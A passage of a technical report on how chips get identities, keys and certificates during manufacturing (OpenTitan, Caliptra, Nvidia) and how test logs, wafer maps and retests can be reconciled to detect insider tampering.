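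| Test unlocked | Test modes, debugging and running code, but not writing the root key | Unlock token |
| Test locked | Same as raw; protects chips in transit | No token needed |
| Development | Debugging, running code, writing the root key | Test-exit token |
| Production | Running code, writing the root key until its group is locked | Test-exit token |
| Production end | Same as production, but the designer can never reopen the chip for repair | Test-exit token |
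| Return for repair | Test modes and debugging again, after the chip erases its owner's data | Repair token unique to the chip |
| Scrap | Only reading the state | No token needed |
| Invalid | Same as scrap | Corrupted or manipulated fuses |

Error correction would normally prevent the chip from rewriting its state. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* explains that the designers avoid this by choosing a sequence of values for each word in which every value, including its check bits, keeps all the 1s of the previous value and adds more. The chip can then move to any later value without causing an error.

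Tokens are 128 bits long, and a chip allows only 24 attempts to change state, including failed ones. It counts each attempt before it checks the token, so an attacker can't get another guess by cutting the power after a wrong one. The chance of finding a random token in 24 guesses is about 1 in 10^37. The limit also applies to accidental failures, so a test program that keeps sending the wrong token will leave the chip stuck in its current state.

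The scrap state could help against someone who takes rejected dies from the scrap bin. The test program can put a failed die in this state without a token, and nobody can reverse it. In Caliptra, this also erases the secrets in the fuses, according to CHIPS Alliance. The state stays readable, so an auditor can check a sample of the scrap. This only works if the test program sends the command and the die still functions well enough to carry it out.

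### The order of operations

OpenTitan's documents differ in some details, but together they support this order:

1. Unlock the raw chip. The tester sends the unlock token through JTAG and resets the chip.
2. Test and trim. Trimming means storing small corrections for the chip's voltages and clocks. Until its own clock is accurate, the chip can use one from the tester, because the fuse controller needs a steady clock to blow fuses reliably.
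3. Write the device ID.
4. Write the test tokens and lock their group. The chip accepts a token only if the group that holds it is locked, so a chip that misses this step can't reach production.
5. Write the configuration and the keys, or hashes of keys, that the chip will use to check its firmware.
6. Close the test modes with the test-exit token, then reset the chip.
7. Create or load the root key and other secrets, and lock them.

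In OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, the tester unlocks the chip at wafer sort, tests it, and writes the ID and tokens. The tester can then lock the chip for transport, and a tester at the next site unlocks it for final test. After each lock or unlock, OpenTitan's *manuf testplan* calls for resetting the chip and reading the state back to confirm that the change worked.

The secrets come last because test modes can give access to almost everything inside the chip. OpenTitan's hardware blocks software from writing the root key in the raw and test states, so an altered test program can't simply move step 7 ahead of step 6. However, OpenTitan warns that someone could bypass such blocks by misusing the test circuits directly. Reading out keys through test or debug ports is a separate risk.

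The order also matters because the device key depends on the earlier steps. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes how the chip derives the key that identifies it from the root key, its life-cycle state, its device ID and a hash of its fuse settings, among other inputs. If any of these changed after the designer issued a certificate, the chip would derive a different key and the certificate would no longer match. The configuration therefore has to be final before the chip requests a certificate from the provisioning server.

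The documents give different orders for steps 5 and 6. *Device Provisioning* puts the product settings after the test modes close, while OpenTitan's newer description of its provisioning system puts most of them, including the boot keys, before. This may be because the boot keys in *Device Provisioning* are in the chip's read-only memory, so the chip can check firmware signatures whatever the fuses contain. The newer design stores the keys in fuses, so they must be written before the chip can check the firmware that installs its secrets.

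Caliptra's life-cycle controller is based on OpenTitan's but adds a manufacturing state between test and production, according to *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a slide deck by Trippel, Munjal and other engineers at Google and Microsoft. While the chip is in the test state, the tester writes the tokens. It then moves the chip to the manufacturing state, where it writes the boot-key hashes and the device secret and collects the certificate request. It moves the chip to production only after these steps.

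In Caliptra, the secret is written after the test modes have closed but before the final state. The CHIPS Alliance guide is unclear about debug access at this point. Its text says that the manufacturing state reopens debug access, but its table shows the ports to the processors closed until someone unlocks them separately. Designers would have to check this on their own chips.

### Writing the ID at wafer sort or final test

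At wafer sort, the prober's position identifies the die being tested. If the tester writes the ID then, every die has one before it leaves the wafer, and the designer can follow it through sawing and packaging. After sawing, the die's original position is known only from the packaging plant's records. An ID first written at final test can't show whether a die came from the wafer listed in those records.

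Some dies given IDs early will fail later. Their numbers leave gaps in the list of shipped chips, and someone has to account for each gap. Writing the IDs at final test avoids this and keeps the job at one site.

The fuses themselves seldom determine whether they must be written on the wafer or after packaging. Kothandaraman and colleagues listed writing after packaging as an advantage of eFuses over older fuses, which a laser has to cut on the bare die. Another IBM paper, *Product specific sub-micron E-fuse reliability and design qualification* (2003), made the same point about repairing packaged chips. A post on Design & Reuse, an industry website, argues that most eFuses can be programmed only on the wafer because they need so much power. The post favours a competing kind of memory, and newer chips are evidence against its claim. Trippel and colleagues, for example, describe Caliptra fuses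 that the chip's owner can blow after delivery.

Packages with several dies strengthen the case for writing IDs at wafer sort. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for example, join two large dies in one package. If only one die has an ID, nothing on the other shows which wafer it came from. If both have an ID and a device key, one package can appear to be two chips, and a simple count of identities will be twice the number of packages. The designer could give every die an ID at wafer sort, read them all at final test, and record them as one package with one main identity. If the package fails, the designer then has to retire all of its IDs together.

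OpenTitan's final-test code checks the new ID against any ID that an earlier step left in flash. As a compromise, the ID can therefore be stored in flash at wafer sort. This keeps the link to the wafer, but the ID isn't permanent until final test.

### Why a device ID proves nothing by itself

Suppose a designer builds the ID from a lot code, a wafer number and a die position. A lot usually contains up to 25 wafers, so the wafer number takes 5 bits. The column and row take 4 bits each. The die in column 5, row 9 of wafer 7 gets the lot code followed by 00111 0101 1001. Its neighbour in column 6 gets the same lot code followed by 00111 0110 1001.

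The last 13 bits can hold 8,192 values, but most of these don't match a real die. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 65 dies of 8 square centimetres, so a full lot of 25 wafers has about 1,625. Anyone who has read one genuine ID and knows the wafer layout can list the IDs of the other dies in the lot. If 45 per cent of the dies are free of defects, as in the earlier example, about 730 of the IDs belong to fully working chips, and a guess from the list has a nearly even chance of matching one.

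OpenTitan's device ID is much longer, at 256 bits, but length alone doesn't make it harder to guess. It starts with 16 bits for the company and 16 for the product, followed by a 64-bit number that may encode the lot and die position. Next is a 32-bit checksum, which anyone can calculate. The designer chooses the other 128 bits for each product. OpenTitan calls this a "non-cryptographic" identifier, and the chip always exposes it through JTAG.

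Random IDs are harder to guess, but anyone who has read one can still repeat it. The RP2350 has a 64-bit random ID, and according to Embassy, there is a 99.97 per cent chance that 100 million chips contain no duplicates.

Predictable IDs do help auditors spot some errors and fakes that they couldn't detect with random IDs. A 5-bit field can hold wafer numbers from 0 to 31, but if a lot has only 25 wafers, an entry for wafer 28 must be an error or a fake. So must an entry for a position beyond the edge of the wafer.

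### How mistakes show up

If the chip loses power or resets during a write, some bits of the word may be blown and others not. The fuse writer usually detects this when it reads the value back, or the chip reports an error at its next start. If the interrupted write was a change of life-cycle state, the chip may end up in the invalid state, where it can only report that state. A partly blown fuse is harder to find, because it can pass the check and fail later.

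Testing a unit twice is harmless if the program skips locked groups, as OpenTitan's does. But if the first run is interrupted after writing a group and before locking it, the group still looks unfinished, and the second run may write the same words again. If the second run also uses a new device ID, the fuses will contain a mixture of the two IDs, with a 1 in every bit where either ID has a 1. The first sign is a write error from the controller, followed by errors when the chip reads the damaged words.

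Using the fuse map of the wrong product is harder to notice, because every write can succeed. The fuse writer reads each value back from the address where it wrote it and finds a match. Some of these chips will report the wrong model or fail to start, but others will work normally with a protection switched off. For instance, OpenTitan has a setting that disables bootstrap, a way of loading firmware into the chip's flash from outside. Bootstrap stays available unless that setting holds one particular value. A program can prevent the mix-up by checking the product code in the device ID before it writes anything, provided that wafer sort has already written the ID.

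Chips with unlocked fuses may pass every functional test too, so someone has to read the digests and look for zeros to find them. If the unlocked group contains OpenTitan's root key, the chip gives its key circuits an invalid value, and a test of the chip's identity should fail at once. If the group contains the device ID, the chip works as usual, but someone with write access could later fill in any words that are still blank.

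### Fuse attestation

In all of these checks, the designer relies on the tester to report what is in the fuses. In an Intel patent, *Fuse attestation to secure the provisioning of secret keys* (Gotze, Li and Iovino, 2014), the chip reports its own fuse values before it receives its key. Gotze, Li and Iovino were mainly concerned with prototypes, which may have debugging features switched on or security features switched off, so a real production key inside one could leak.

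The method uses two keys that the tester never sees in readable form. The global key G is part of the chip's wiring and is the same in every chip made from the same masks. The chip derives the other key, P, from a PUF, so P is different for each chip. Writing E_G(…) for data that the chip has encrypted with G, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The chip sends its ID along with E_G(ID, P). The key server, which also knows G, decrypts this and checks that the two IDs match. The server now has P, and it knows that the sender has G.
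2. The chip sends E_P(F, ID), where F is its fuse settings. The server decrypts F and checks it against the rules for a production chip of that model.
3. If F passes, the server sends back E_P(K, ID), where K is the new secret key. The tester passes this on but can't read it. The chip decrypts it, checks the ID and burns K into its fuses.

This would catch a wrong fuse map or a protection left off, as long as the rules cover that setting. It would also stop a tester from describing a prototype as a production chip. But the method depends on G staying secret, because anyone who extracts it from one chip or from the design files can invent an ID and a P, report correct fuse settings and receive a real key. A scrapped die with the right settings would also pass, unless the server compared its ID with a list of dies the designer had approved. The report covers the fuses at only one moment, so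 any that are still unlocked could change afterwards. The patent is not evidence that Intel uses the method in its factories.

OpenTitan gets a similar effect because its device key depends on the hash of the fuse settings, which exposes later changes. But if the settings were wrong from the start, the chip still derives a working key from them, and the designer has to notice the unexpected hash. The feature is also optional. The chip uses its real fuse settings only if one of the fuses that the test house writes holds a specific value. Otherwise, it uses a value supplied with its firmware.

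## Supplying keys and certificates on the test floor

Designers can supply a chip's device key and certificate in three ways. In injection, a machine outside the chip makes the key and the tester loads it. In on-site signing, the chip makes its own key and a provisioning server on the test floor signs the certificate. In off-site signing, the chip also makes its own key, but a signing authority elsewhere receives the public key and returns the certificate later.

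A provisioning server is a computer that supplies the testers with keys, tokens or certificates. It usually keeps its own secrets in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses secret keys without revealing them.

An insider at the test house could steal device keys if they are injected there, or a key that can certify new chips if certificates are signed there. Off-site signing avoids both risks, but the signing authority never communicates with the chip directly, so it has to trust a list of public keys supplied by someone else.

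### Injecting keys from outside the chip

UTAC's Singapore plant uses injection for security chips. The customer transfers a set of keys to its own server at the plant. The tester fetches keys from this server, which UTAC calls a black box, to give each chip its own identity data.

UTAC writes that it provides only the isolated network and physical security for this server, but it also writes in the same document that customers have physical control of their servers. A customer would need to find out who can open the server's cabinet.

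The black box keeps UTAC's staff from accessing the stored keys, but UTAC owns the tester that receives them. UTAC does not mention any encryption between the black box and the chip. If the keys pass through the tester unencrypted, anyone who controls the tester can copy each one as it passes through.

Intel offers injection as one of several options. Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) at Intel describe loading chips with keys that the company's Key Generation Facility made in advance. They consider this cheap and flexible, but rate a PUF as one of the most effective options because it creates keys that nobody can extract. Intel has also built secure computing infrastructure for work at outside test houses and approved it for data classified as "Intel Top Secret", according to its *Innovations in Confidential Manufacturing Improve Security and Scalability* (2025).

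OpenTitan's version of injection hides the keys from the tester. It relies on a secret K that the chip and the provisioning server already share:

1. The chip creates a temporary key pair. It sends the tester its device ID, the temporary public key and a tag, MAC(K, message). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a short value that only someone who knows K can calculate.
2. The tester passes all this to the server, which calculates the tag again. If the two tags differ, the tester stops.
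3. The server generates the chip's secrets and certificate, and encrypts them so that only the holder of the temporary private key can read them.
4. The tester delivers the encrypted data in pieces of 1 kilobyte. The chip checks that the sender's public key is on a list in its firmware, decrypts the data and stores the secrets.
5. The tester loads the factory firmware. The chip starts up, derives its public key and compares it with the one in the certificate.

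The tester never sees the chip's secrets, but the server does. The last step would also catch a certificate that belongs to another chip.

Richardson (2025), in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, explains that such encryption is often missing because a new device usually has no key yet for the factory to encrypt with. OpenTitan solves this with a temporary key pair, and the tag shows that the public key came from the chip rather than from a dishonest tester.

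Injection has practical advantages too. As Richardson points out, the factory can use a random number generator that it knows to be good. It can also prepare keys and certificates in advance, so a slow or broken connection to the signing authority doesn't stop production. But injection may expose the keys to people or equipment in the factory. If the factory makes each key just before use and never stores it, a thief has much less time to steal it, but production again has to wait for each certificate.

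In a variant, the chip supplier puts a random secret seed in each chip and gives the device manufacturer a list of the seeds, often by courier. The chip and the manufacturer run the same calculation on the seed and get the same key pair. The manufacturer can then prepare certificates in another country without involving the factory. However, anyone who steals the list can calculate the device key for every seed on it.

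### Signing certificates on the test floor

If the chip generates its own key pair, the private key never has to leave it. This requires a good random number generator on the chip, and Richardson notes that attackers have succeeded against devices with poor ones.

The server also has to decide whether a public key comes from one of the designer's chips. A device normally shows this with its certificate, but a new chip doesn't have one. OpenTitan therefore gives each die a secret at wafer sort, and the chip uses this secret to authenticate its certificate request at final test.

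OpenTitan's provisioning server, called the provisioning appliance, sits on the site's local network with an HSM attached and runs only signed software. A cloud service checks the appliance's identity, then sends it the secrets it needs to sign certificates on the designer's behalf. OpenTitan doesn't trust the foundry or the test house to keep device secrets or signing keys, and on the test floor it trusts only the appliance and the chip with secrets.

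The tester opens each session with a token for the product it is testing. The two machines can also check each other's certificates, but OpenTitan lists this as optional. At wafer sort, the messages are as follows:

1. The tester unlocks the die and loads a small firmware program. The die sends its device ID, and the tester checks the format.
2. The tester asks the appliance for three values: a 256-bit wafer authentication secret and the die's two test tokens.
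3. The appliance generates the values and sends them to the tester.
4. The tester passes them to the die.

OpenTitan's description of the signing software includes HSM setup instructions that load two 256-bit secrets, labelled "low security" and "high security". The wafer authentication secret and the tokens have the same labels. This suggests that the appliance calculates each chip's values from these two secrets, so that it can recalculate the values at final test without storing a list. If so, anyone who stole the high-security secret might be able to calculate every chip's wafer authentication secret.

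After packaging, the tester unlocks the chip again, writes its settings and closes the test modes. The remaining messages are:

5. The tester asks the appliance for the chip's repair token. The appliance encrypts the token with a public key whose private half is in an offline HSM, and keeps no copy.
6. The chip drafts its certificates. It authenticates the draft with a key derived from the wafer authentication secret, and sends the draft and the resulting code to the tester.
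7. The tester forwards both to the appliance.
8. The appliance checks the code. If it is correct, the appliance signs the certificates.
9. The tester sends the signed certificates back to the chip.

In OpenTitan's older description of the exchange, the chip sends its draft certificates, which contain its public keys, along with a code. The code is a MAC of the draft certificates, computed with the key derived from the wafer authentication secret. If a dishonest tester puts its own public key in the draft certificates, the code no longer matches, and the tester can't calculate a new one without the derived key. In the same description, the certificate comes back with a similar code, so the chip can also reject a substitute.

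The device key stays inside the chip, but the wafer authentication secret passes through the tester at wafer sort, and OpenTitan describes no encryption for this step. Someone who recorded the secret there could calculate W and later authenticate a false request at final test.

Because of this weakness, the older document assumes that the foundry and the test house do not collude to attack the authentication, although it considers some mitigations. The assumption makes sense if the foundry does wafer sort and another company does final test. If one test house does both, its staff can attack the authentication without outside help. Designers who want to guard against this should have different companies do the two steps, or encrypt the secret on its way to the die.

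An insider could misuse the signing step, because even a genuine request shows only that the sender has the right secret, not that the chip passed its tests or that the designer wanted another chip.

Caliptra, the security block for data-centre chips, has a similar procedure. In the CHIPS Alliance provisioning guide, the tester obtains a certificate signing request, the standard message for requesting a certificate, from the chip. The chip adds an authentication code to the request, and the tester forwards both to an HSM, which checks the code before signing. The guide recommends keeping the HSM on an isolated manufacturing network.

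The code is a recent addition. The Caliptra specification, also from CHIPS Alliance, says that version 1.0 alone did not fully prevent an attacker between the chip and the HSM from submitting their own request. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of the requests, and Caliptra's hardware documentation lists the key used for this among the main changes. Chips with version 1.0 needed some other protection, which the specification left to each designer.

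### Signing certificates elsewhere

Chowdhury and colleagues describe a service in which the signing key never goes to the test house:

1. At wafer sort, the chip makes its key from a PUF or a random number generator, and the tester reads out the public key.
2. The site lists the public key and the chip's unique identifier in a file called a manifest, then signs the manifest with a key that the signing facility already trusts.
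3. The site sends the manifest to Intel's Certificate Generation Facility by secure file transfer or through a cloud service.
4. The facility creates a certificate request for each public key and sends it to a certificate authority, which signs the certificate. The root key can be in HSMs at a secure facility with no network connection, or the customer can provide its own authority.
5. The certificates go back to the test house, which writes them into fuses or flash at a later test.
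6. The site physically disables access to the certificate storage, although the chip's firmware can still use the certificate.

Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a third party can safely do the fusing because certificates contain no secrets. They are right about the risk of theft. If the site puts a certificate in the wrong chip, the chip's public key won't match it, so a simple check will reveal the mistake.

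The manifest is a greater weakness, because it is the facility's only evidence that a public key came from a real chip. Chowdhury and colleagues don't specify who holds the key that signs it. If the signing key is on an ordinary computer at the test house, someone who controls that computer could add a public key of their own to the manifest. The facility's strong protection of its root key would not prevent this.

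A standard certificate request wouldn't solve the problem either. The requester signs it with the private key that matches the public key in the request, which proves only that the requester has that key. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, notes that such a request doesn't show which device it came from. Under the draft, the device signs an outer envelope around the request with a key that already has a certificate. A chip that has just come off the wafer has no such key, so the factory needs something like OpenTitan's wafer authentication secret.

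A designer could combine the two approaches by having each chip authenticate its own request and an off-site authority check the code and sign. The authority would no longer depend on the manifest alone, and the site would not need a signing key. Whoever runs wafer sort could still steal the authentication secrets unless the designer encrypted them.

Caliptra lets companies sign certificates at several points, as Trippel and colleagues explain. A company that makes chips for its own use can sign the certificate requests during testing or save them in a secure database and sign them later. If it makes chips for another company, the tester collects the requests and the chipmaker sends them securely to the buyer. The buyer signs them when the chips arrive, so the chips ship without certificates. If the chips are for the open market, the chipmaker signs the certificates itself and ships the chips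 with them.

Certificate size also affects whether the test house can write the certificates into fuses. According to CHIPS Alliance, a Caliptra certificate needs a 96-byte signature with ECDSA, the older method, and a 4,627-byte signature with ML-DSA-87, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. If half the bits are 1s and each fuse takes 20 microseconds to blow, as in IBM's memory, writing the ECDSA signature would take about 8 milliseconds and the ML-DSA signature about 0.4 seconds. The ML-DSA signature would also take up about 37,000 fuses. CHIPS Alliance advises storing the signatures in other permanent memory or on an accessible service. The fuses then hold only 96 bytes of certificate attributes, which Caliptra uses to reconstruct the certificate at start-up.

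### Exposure, delays and outages

The table compares typical versions of the three arrangements. Actual sites can combine them.

| | Injection | On-site signing | Off-site signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main secrets at the site | Device keys | Signing key and chip authentication secrets | Possibly the key that signs manifests |
| Who can see a device key | The machine that makes it, the server, and the tester if there is no encryption | Only the chip | Only the chip |
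| Need for an outside connection | To deliver more keys | To set up the server and send records | To send each batch of public keys and receive certificates |
| Possible delay during testing | Fetching the key | Making the key and waiting for the signature | Making the key |
| If the outside connection fails | Work continues until the keys run out | Work continues while the local server has what it needs | Wafer sort continues, but later steps may have to wait for certificates |

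A stolen device key lets the thief impersonate one chip, but a stolen signing key lets them certify as many keys as they like until the designer notices the theft and revokes the signing key. An HSM makes a signing key much harder to copy, but it will still sign any request it accepts. So on-site signing protects individual device keys well but puts a more valuable key at the test house.

Richardson reports that production managers worry about testers having to wait for a certificate authority. Measured times are hard to find, but the effect of the delay depends mainly on how long the whole test takes. If a signature takes 0.2 seconds to come back, it adds 10 per cent to the test time of a small chip that spends 2 seconds on the tester, but less than 0.1 per cent to that of a large processor that spends 5 minutes there. The delay is therefore a weak reason to keep a signing key on the floor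 of a site that tests AI chips.

The risk of an outage is a better reason, since a broken connection could leave expensive testers idle. OpenTitan requires the appliance to cope with unstable connections by storing messages until it can send them. The appliance can keep working without the internet, but every tester that depends on the appliance stops if it fails. Because the appliance gets its secrets from the cloud service only after an identity check, the designer could ship a replacement with no secrets inside.

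If the chip makes its key at wafer sort, an off-site authority has the days or weeks of packaging to return the certificate, so the test site can avoid most of the wait. If the chip makes its key only at final test, the site has to wait for the signature or handle the chip again later.

If provisioning is interrupted, a chip that has already stored its own key can request a certificate again with the same public key. With injection, the tester might lose contact after sending a key but before the chip confirms storing it. Two chips may then share an identity if the server gives that key to another chip, and if it issues a new key instead, someone has to account for the old one.

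The appliance keeps no copy of OpenTitan's repair token, so if the site loses the encrypted token before the designer receives it, the designer may never be able to reopen that chip for repair.

### Designs with one key for every chip

Some designs build the same secret key into every chip, which avoids preparing each die separately. Arm's Runtime Security Engine (RSE), a block that chip designers can add to larger chips, is one example. *RSE provisioning*, part of the documentation for the open-source firmware project Trusted Firmware-M, calls this secret the RTL key. RTL, or register-transfer level, is the code from which engineers generate a chip's circuits, so the name implies that all chips of a design have the same key.

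The chip uses the RTL key to decide whether to accept its first keys and settings:

1. Equipment connected to the debug port sets the blank chip to production mode, then loads a bundle of data and code into its memory.
2. The chip enters a secure provisioning mode, which resets it, blocks debugging of the RSE and makes the RTL key available.
3. The chip uses the RTL key to check and decrypt the bundle.
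4. Code from the bundle creates a unique key with the chip's own random number generator. It writes this key into the fuses, along with shared keys and settings from the bundle.
5. After another reset, the chip accepts a second bundle, this time protected by a key from the first one.

One bundle can serve a whole product, which is convenient for the test house because no server has to prepare a separate message for each chip. But the RTL key has the same weakness as the global key in Intel's fuse attestation patent, because anyone who extracts the RTL key can make bundles that every unprovisioned chip of that design will accept. Trusted Firmware-M also describes no step that ties a bundle to one particular chip, so someone could probably load a genuine bundle into a die from the scrap bin.

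The chip can check incoming data with the RTL key, but that key alone doesn't let a server check the chip, so the designer still needs a separate way to recognise genuine certificate requests.

Engineers can set a chip to test-chip mode. The RTL key then reads as zero, so anyone can make a bundle that the chip accepts. The designer therefore has to confirm that finished chips are in production mode. Trusted Firmware-M warns that its software does not yet support encrypted bundles, even though the file names contain the word "encrypted". With that version, anyone who can read the tester's files can read the keys in the bundle. A manufacturer may use its own software that encrypts bundles.

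Caliptra uses a shared hardware key to decrypt the secret from which a chip derives its device key. The secret is stored encrypted in the chip's fuses, and the hardware decrypts it at start-up. It can come from outside the chip or, in a newer version of the design, the chip can generate it from a 512-bit random number. For secrets from outside, CHIPS Alliance tells designers to ask whether anyone involved could put the same secret in several chips or use the hardware key to decrypt it.

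The authentication code on Caliptra's certificate requests raises a similar question. The HSM needs a matching key to check the code, but CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide doesn't specify whether each chip has its own. If all chips share one, an attacker who extracts it from a single chip could authenticate false requests for any chip of that design.

### What Nvidia, AMD and Google have published

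Nvidia writes in a blog post on the H100's security features that each chip has a unique private key "burned into the fuses" and that the public key "is retained for the provisioning of the device certificate". The post doesn't specify whether the chip or an outside machine generates the private key, whether the tester can see it, or where the signing takes place. The wording may suggest injection, but a chip can also burn a key that it generated itself. All three arrangements would fit the description.

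In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, outside researchers Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) studied the H100 through experiments, patents and Nvidia's open-source driver code. An Nvidia authority called the "Provisioner CA" signs the certificate for each chip's identity key. The chip supplies that certificate and another for signing reports, and the driver supplies the three above them, including the root. Software that checks the chip replaces this root certificate with its own copy, so a malicious driver can't substitute a false one.

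The name "Provisioner CA" suggests an authority dedicated to production, but the signing key could be at a test house or at Nvidia's headquarters. Gu and colleagues complain about the lack of public specifications. They found that Nvidia's patents and one of its presentations differ on which of the H100's internal processors produces the signed reports.

Some Nvidia network switches contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip that holds an identity key. In documentation last updated in March 2026, Nvidia describes a root authority, an intermediate authority at headquarters and, below it, a separate authority for each manufacturing facility that directly certifies and provisions the devices. This looks like on-site signing, although Nvidia doesn't specify there whether each facility's signing key is physically on site. If someone misused one facility's key, Nvidia could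 revoke that authority without affecting devices from other facilities.

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that BlueField-3, a network processor, gets three certificates with its firmware and a fourth in write-protected memory during production. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, which covers a switch system for its GB200 products, says that only the components that sign reports have their private keys. The factory would then have no stored copy, but an outside machine could still have made the keys and then deleted them. BlueField-3 and the switch system are network products, and NVIDIA may supply keys to its AI processors differently.

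Engineers from AMD and Google have helped write public designs for chip identity, including Caliptra. Staff from AMD, Google, Nvidia and Broadcom also contributed to the Open Compute Project draft, which starts with a device that already has a key and certificate from its vendor. These documents show which methods the companies' engineers consider suitable, but not how any particular AMD or Google AI chip gets its key.

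The draft also describes how a data-centre operator can check the vendor's certificate when a chip arrives, then issue its own certificate for the chip. If someone later steals the vendor's signing key, the operator can still rely on its own certificates for chips it has already accepted.

Caliptra owners can also write their own random values into reserved fuses. The chip then derives a new key from these values and its factory secret, so someone who stole only the factory secret can't calculate the new key. But the owner still has to be sure that the device is genuine when it arrives. CHIPS Alliance warns that the factory identity can't be the only evidence at that point, because a thief with the factory secret could use it to register a false key.

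These measures protect owners against a dishonest or careless factory. They are much less useful to a government that wants to track exported chips, because the owner may be the one trying to cheat. The government would still depend on the identity the chip received during manufacturing.

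## Logging each chip and making the counts agree

If a provisioning server signs a certificate for the wrong chip, the certificate doesn't reveal the error, so the designer has to compare the server's log with the other records of the same production lot. A chip can leave up to six kinds of record, and different people can change them.

| Record | What it contains | What writes it | Who could change it |
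|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's data log | Results of every run | The tester, as the test program directs | Site test engineers, or anyone with write access to the files |
| Wafer map | A pass or failure code for each die position | The tester and prober, then inspection staff | Engineers with access to the map software |
| Lot counts | Good and rejected units after each step | The production system, from operators' scans and machine reports | The production-system administrator |
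| Provisioning server's log | Each request and signature, with the device ID and public key | The server | The server's administrator, who may work for the designer |
| Scrap record | Rejects in storage, returned or destroyed | Staff who handle rejects | The same staff, if the second person at a handover cooperates |
| Fuses | Device ID, settings and life-cycle state | The fuse writer | Nobody can reset a blown fuse, but unlocked groups can still gain 1s |

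These entries combine the arrangements Hsu and UTAC describe with common industry practice. UTAC's production system logs every step and who carried it out, which helps an investigator as long as nobody has edited the log.

Two records are a useful check on each other only if the same person can't change both. The test house's staff control four of the six records. The provisioning server's log is more independent if the designer runs the server, and the fuses are hard for anyone to falsify once they are written.

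### The tester's data log

Many testers save their results in the Standard Test Data Format (STDF), which Teradyne created. In 2010 Teradyne gave SEMI, a chip industry association, a free worldwide licence to develop the format, according to Electronic Design's *Teradyne Grants SEMI License to the Standard Test Data Format* (2010).

An STDF file is a long sequence of short records. *Standard Test Data Format (STDF) V4* (2007) requires a record near the start that gives the lot ID, the type of tester, the name of the test program and the time when testing began. The same record has optional fields for the program's revision number, the operator's name and the tester's mode, such as production, engineering or maintenance, and a designer should insist on all three. If a chip received a certificate while the tester was in engineering mode, for example, somebody should have to explain why.

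Each run on a chip then gets an opening and a closing record, with the measurements in between. The closing record always gives the number of tests and the chip's bin. It also has flags for whether the chip passed, whether the run ended abnormally and whether it replaces an earlier run. All the fields that identify the chip are optional: its wafer coordinates, a part ID and a text field. The specification advises including either the coordinates or the part ID, because the results are of little use for analysis without one of them.

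The part ID is easy to confuse with the device ID in the fuses. According to NI's *Customizing STDF PRR Field Values (TSM)* (2026), the test equipment maker's software numbers parts in sequence by default. Under the 2007 specification, a program that logs a chip's electronic ID puts it at the end of the text field, after a colon. Without that ID, the log of a final test shows that a chip passed but not which one. NI's software also lets the test program set the part ID and text fields, so an altered program could log an ID that differs from the one in the fuses.

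Editing a finished file is not difficult either. STDF has no field for a digital signature. It does have an audit record for programs that modify a file, but the record holds only the time of the change and the command that made it, according to the source code of Docs.rs' *rust-stdf 0.3.1*, an open-source library for reading the format. Audit records are also optional, so someone who wants to hide a change can leave them out. The designer could guard against this by having each tester send out a copy of its results, or a hash of them, as soon as a run ends. A file edited later would then not match what the tester sent.

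### Wafer maps

The packaging plant uses the wafer map to decide which dies to keep. In an early version of the process, described in slides by Banke (2006), the test site sent the map to the packaging plant by file transfer and shipped the wafers separately. The plant's machine read the lot and wafer numbers on each wafer, matched them with the map and picked out only the dies in bin 1. UTAC's packaging line also downloads a map and picks the electrically good dies.

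Whoever can edit the map can therefore choose which dies get packaged. If an insider changes a failed die's code to a pass, the machine will pick the die and send it on to final test with the others, so the insider doesn't have to steal it from the scrap bin.

SEMI (2024) defines the data in these maps in its standard E142, which covers wafers, the frames that hold them during sawing, strips of packages, and trays. Huntley writes in *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* that the same data model can track a die into a package with several dies and then onto a circuit board. For a processor made of two large dies, the record would show which wafer position each die came from.

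The map and the tester's log often disagree for innocent reasons. One is inking, in which the test site discards dies that passed but may fail early because they are close to dies that failed. Inking might reduce 1,060 passes in the log to 1,050 good dies on the map. *Automated Die Inking* (Xanthopoulos, Neckermann and colleagues, 2020) explains that staff traditionally choose which dies to discard by looking at each wafer, and proposes a machine-learning method to replace this manual work.

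Coordinates are another cause. In April 2026 SEMI noted that the coordinates in wafer test data depend on the prober and its settings and probably don't match those of E142. If the prober numbers ten columns from the left and the map numbers them from the right, a die in column 3 of the log is in column 8 of the map. SEMI is considering an addition to E142 that would convert one system into the other.

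A coordinate error shifts the recorded position of every die on the wafer in the same way, and inking only changes passes to fails. If a single die changes from fail to pass, the tester's log should contain a retest that explains it.

The production system's lot count may not be an independent check on the wafer map. In a tutorial from Critical Manufacturing, which sells production-system software, users change the bin codes in a wafer map and the software automatically updates the lot quantity. With that feature switched on, an insider who edits the map also changes the count to match.

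### Telling a retest from a second chip

Testers routinely retest some chips, often after a poor contact. IEEE (2008), a working-group note on test programs, describes a "reprobe" bin, where the tester puts a doubtful part before retesting it once. Sometimes the site reruns an entire lot, and STDF has an optional code for how many times it has done so.

A chip that is tested twice appears twice in the detailed log, so the software has to determine whether the two entries are for the same chip, and the evidence may be weak. In NI's *Retesting a DUT (TSM)* (2026), a run counts as a retest if the handler or prober sends a part ID or die coordinates that match an earlier part. The software then discards the earlier bin result and leaves the part count unchanged.

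An insider could therefore disguise a second chip as a retest by putting a reject in the socket and giving it the part ID of a chip that has already passed. The number of parts would stay the same. One chip can also be mistaken for two, because NI lets users assign a new part ID at each retest.

In NI's software, the file's summary totals for parts and bins include only the last run of each chip, while the totals for each test include every run. A designer who receives only the summaries can therefore tell that some chips were retested, but not which ones. Identifying them requires the detailed records, which the file keeps for every run.

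The state of the chip's fuses is better evidence. On a retest, the fuses should already be written and locked, whereas a second chip arrives with blank ones. If the program logs the state of the fuses before it wrote anything, the designer can tell a retest from a second chip even when both runs report the same device ID. A rejected chip with fuses written in an earlier run would report its own device ID, unless the program logged a false one.

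Electrical measurements also help identify a chip, because leakage current and similar properties vary from die to die. If a chip draws 1.84 amperes in one run and 1.86 in the next at the same temperature, it is probably the same chip. A reading of 1.31 would suggest a different one. Overlapping test times on two testers would also indicate different chips, since one chip can't be in both at once.

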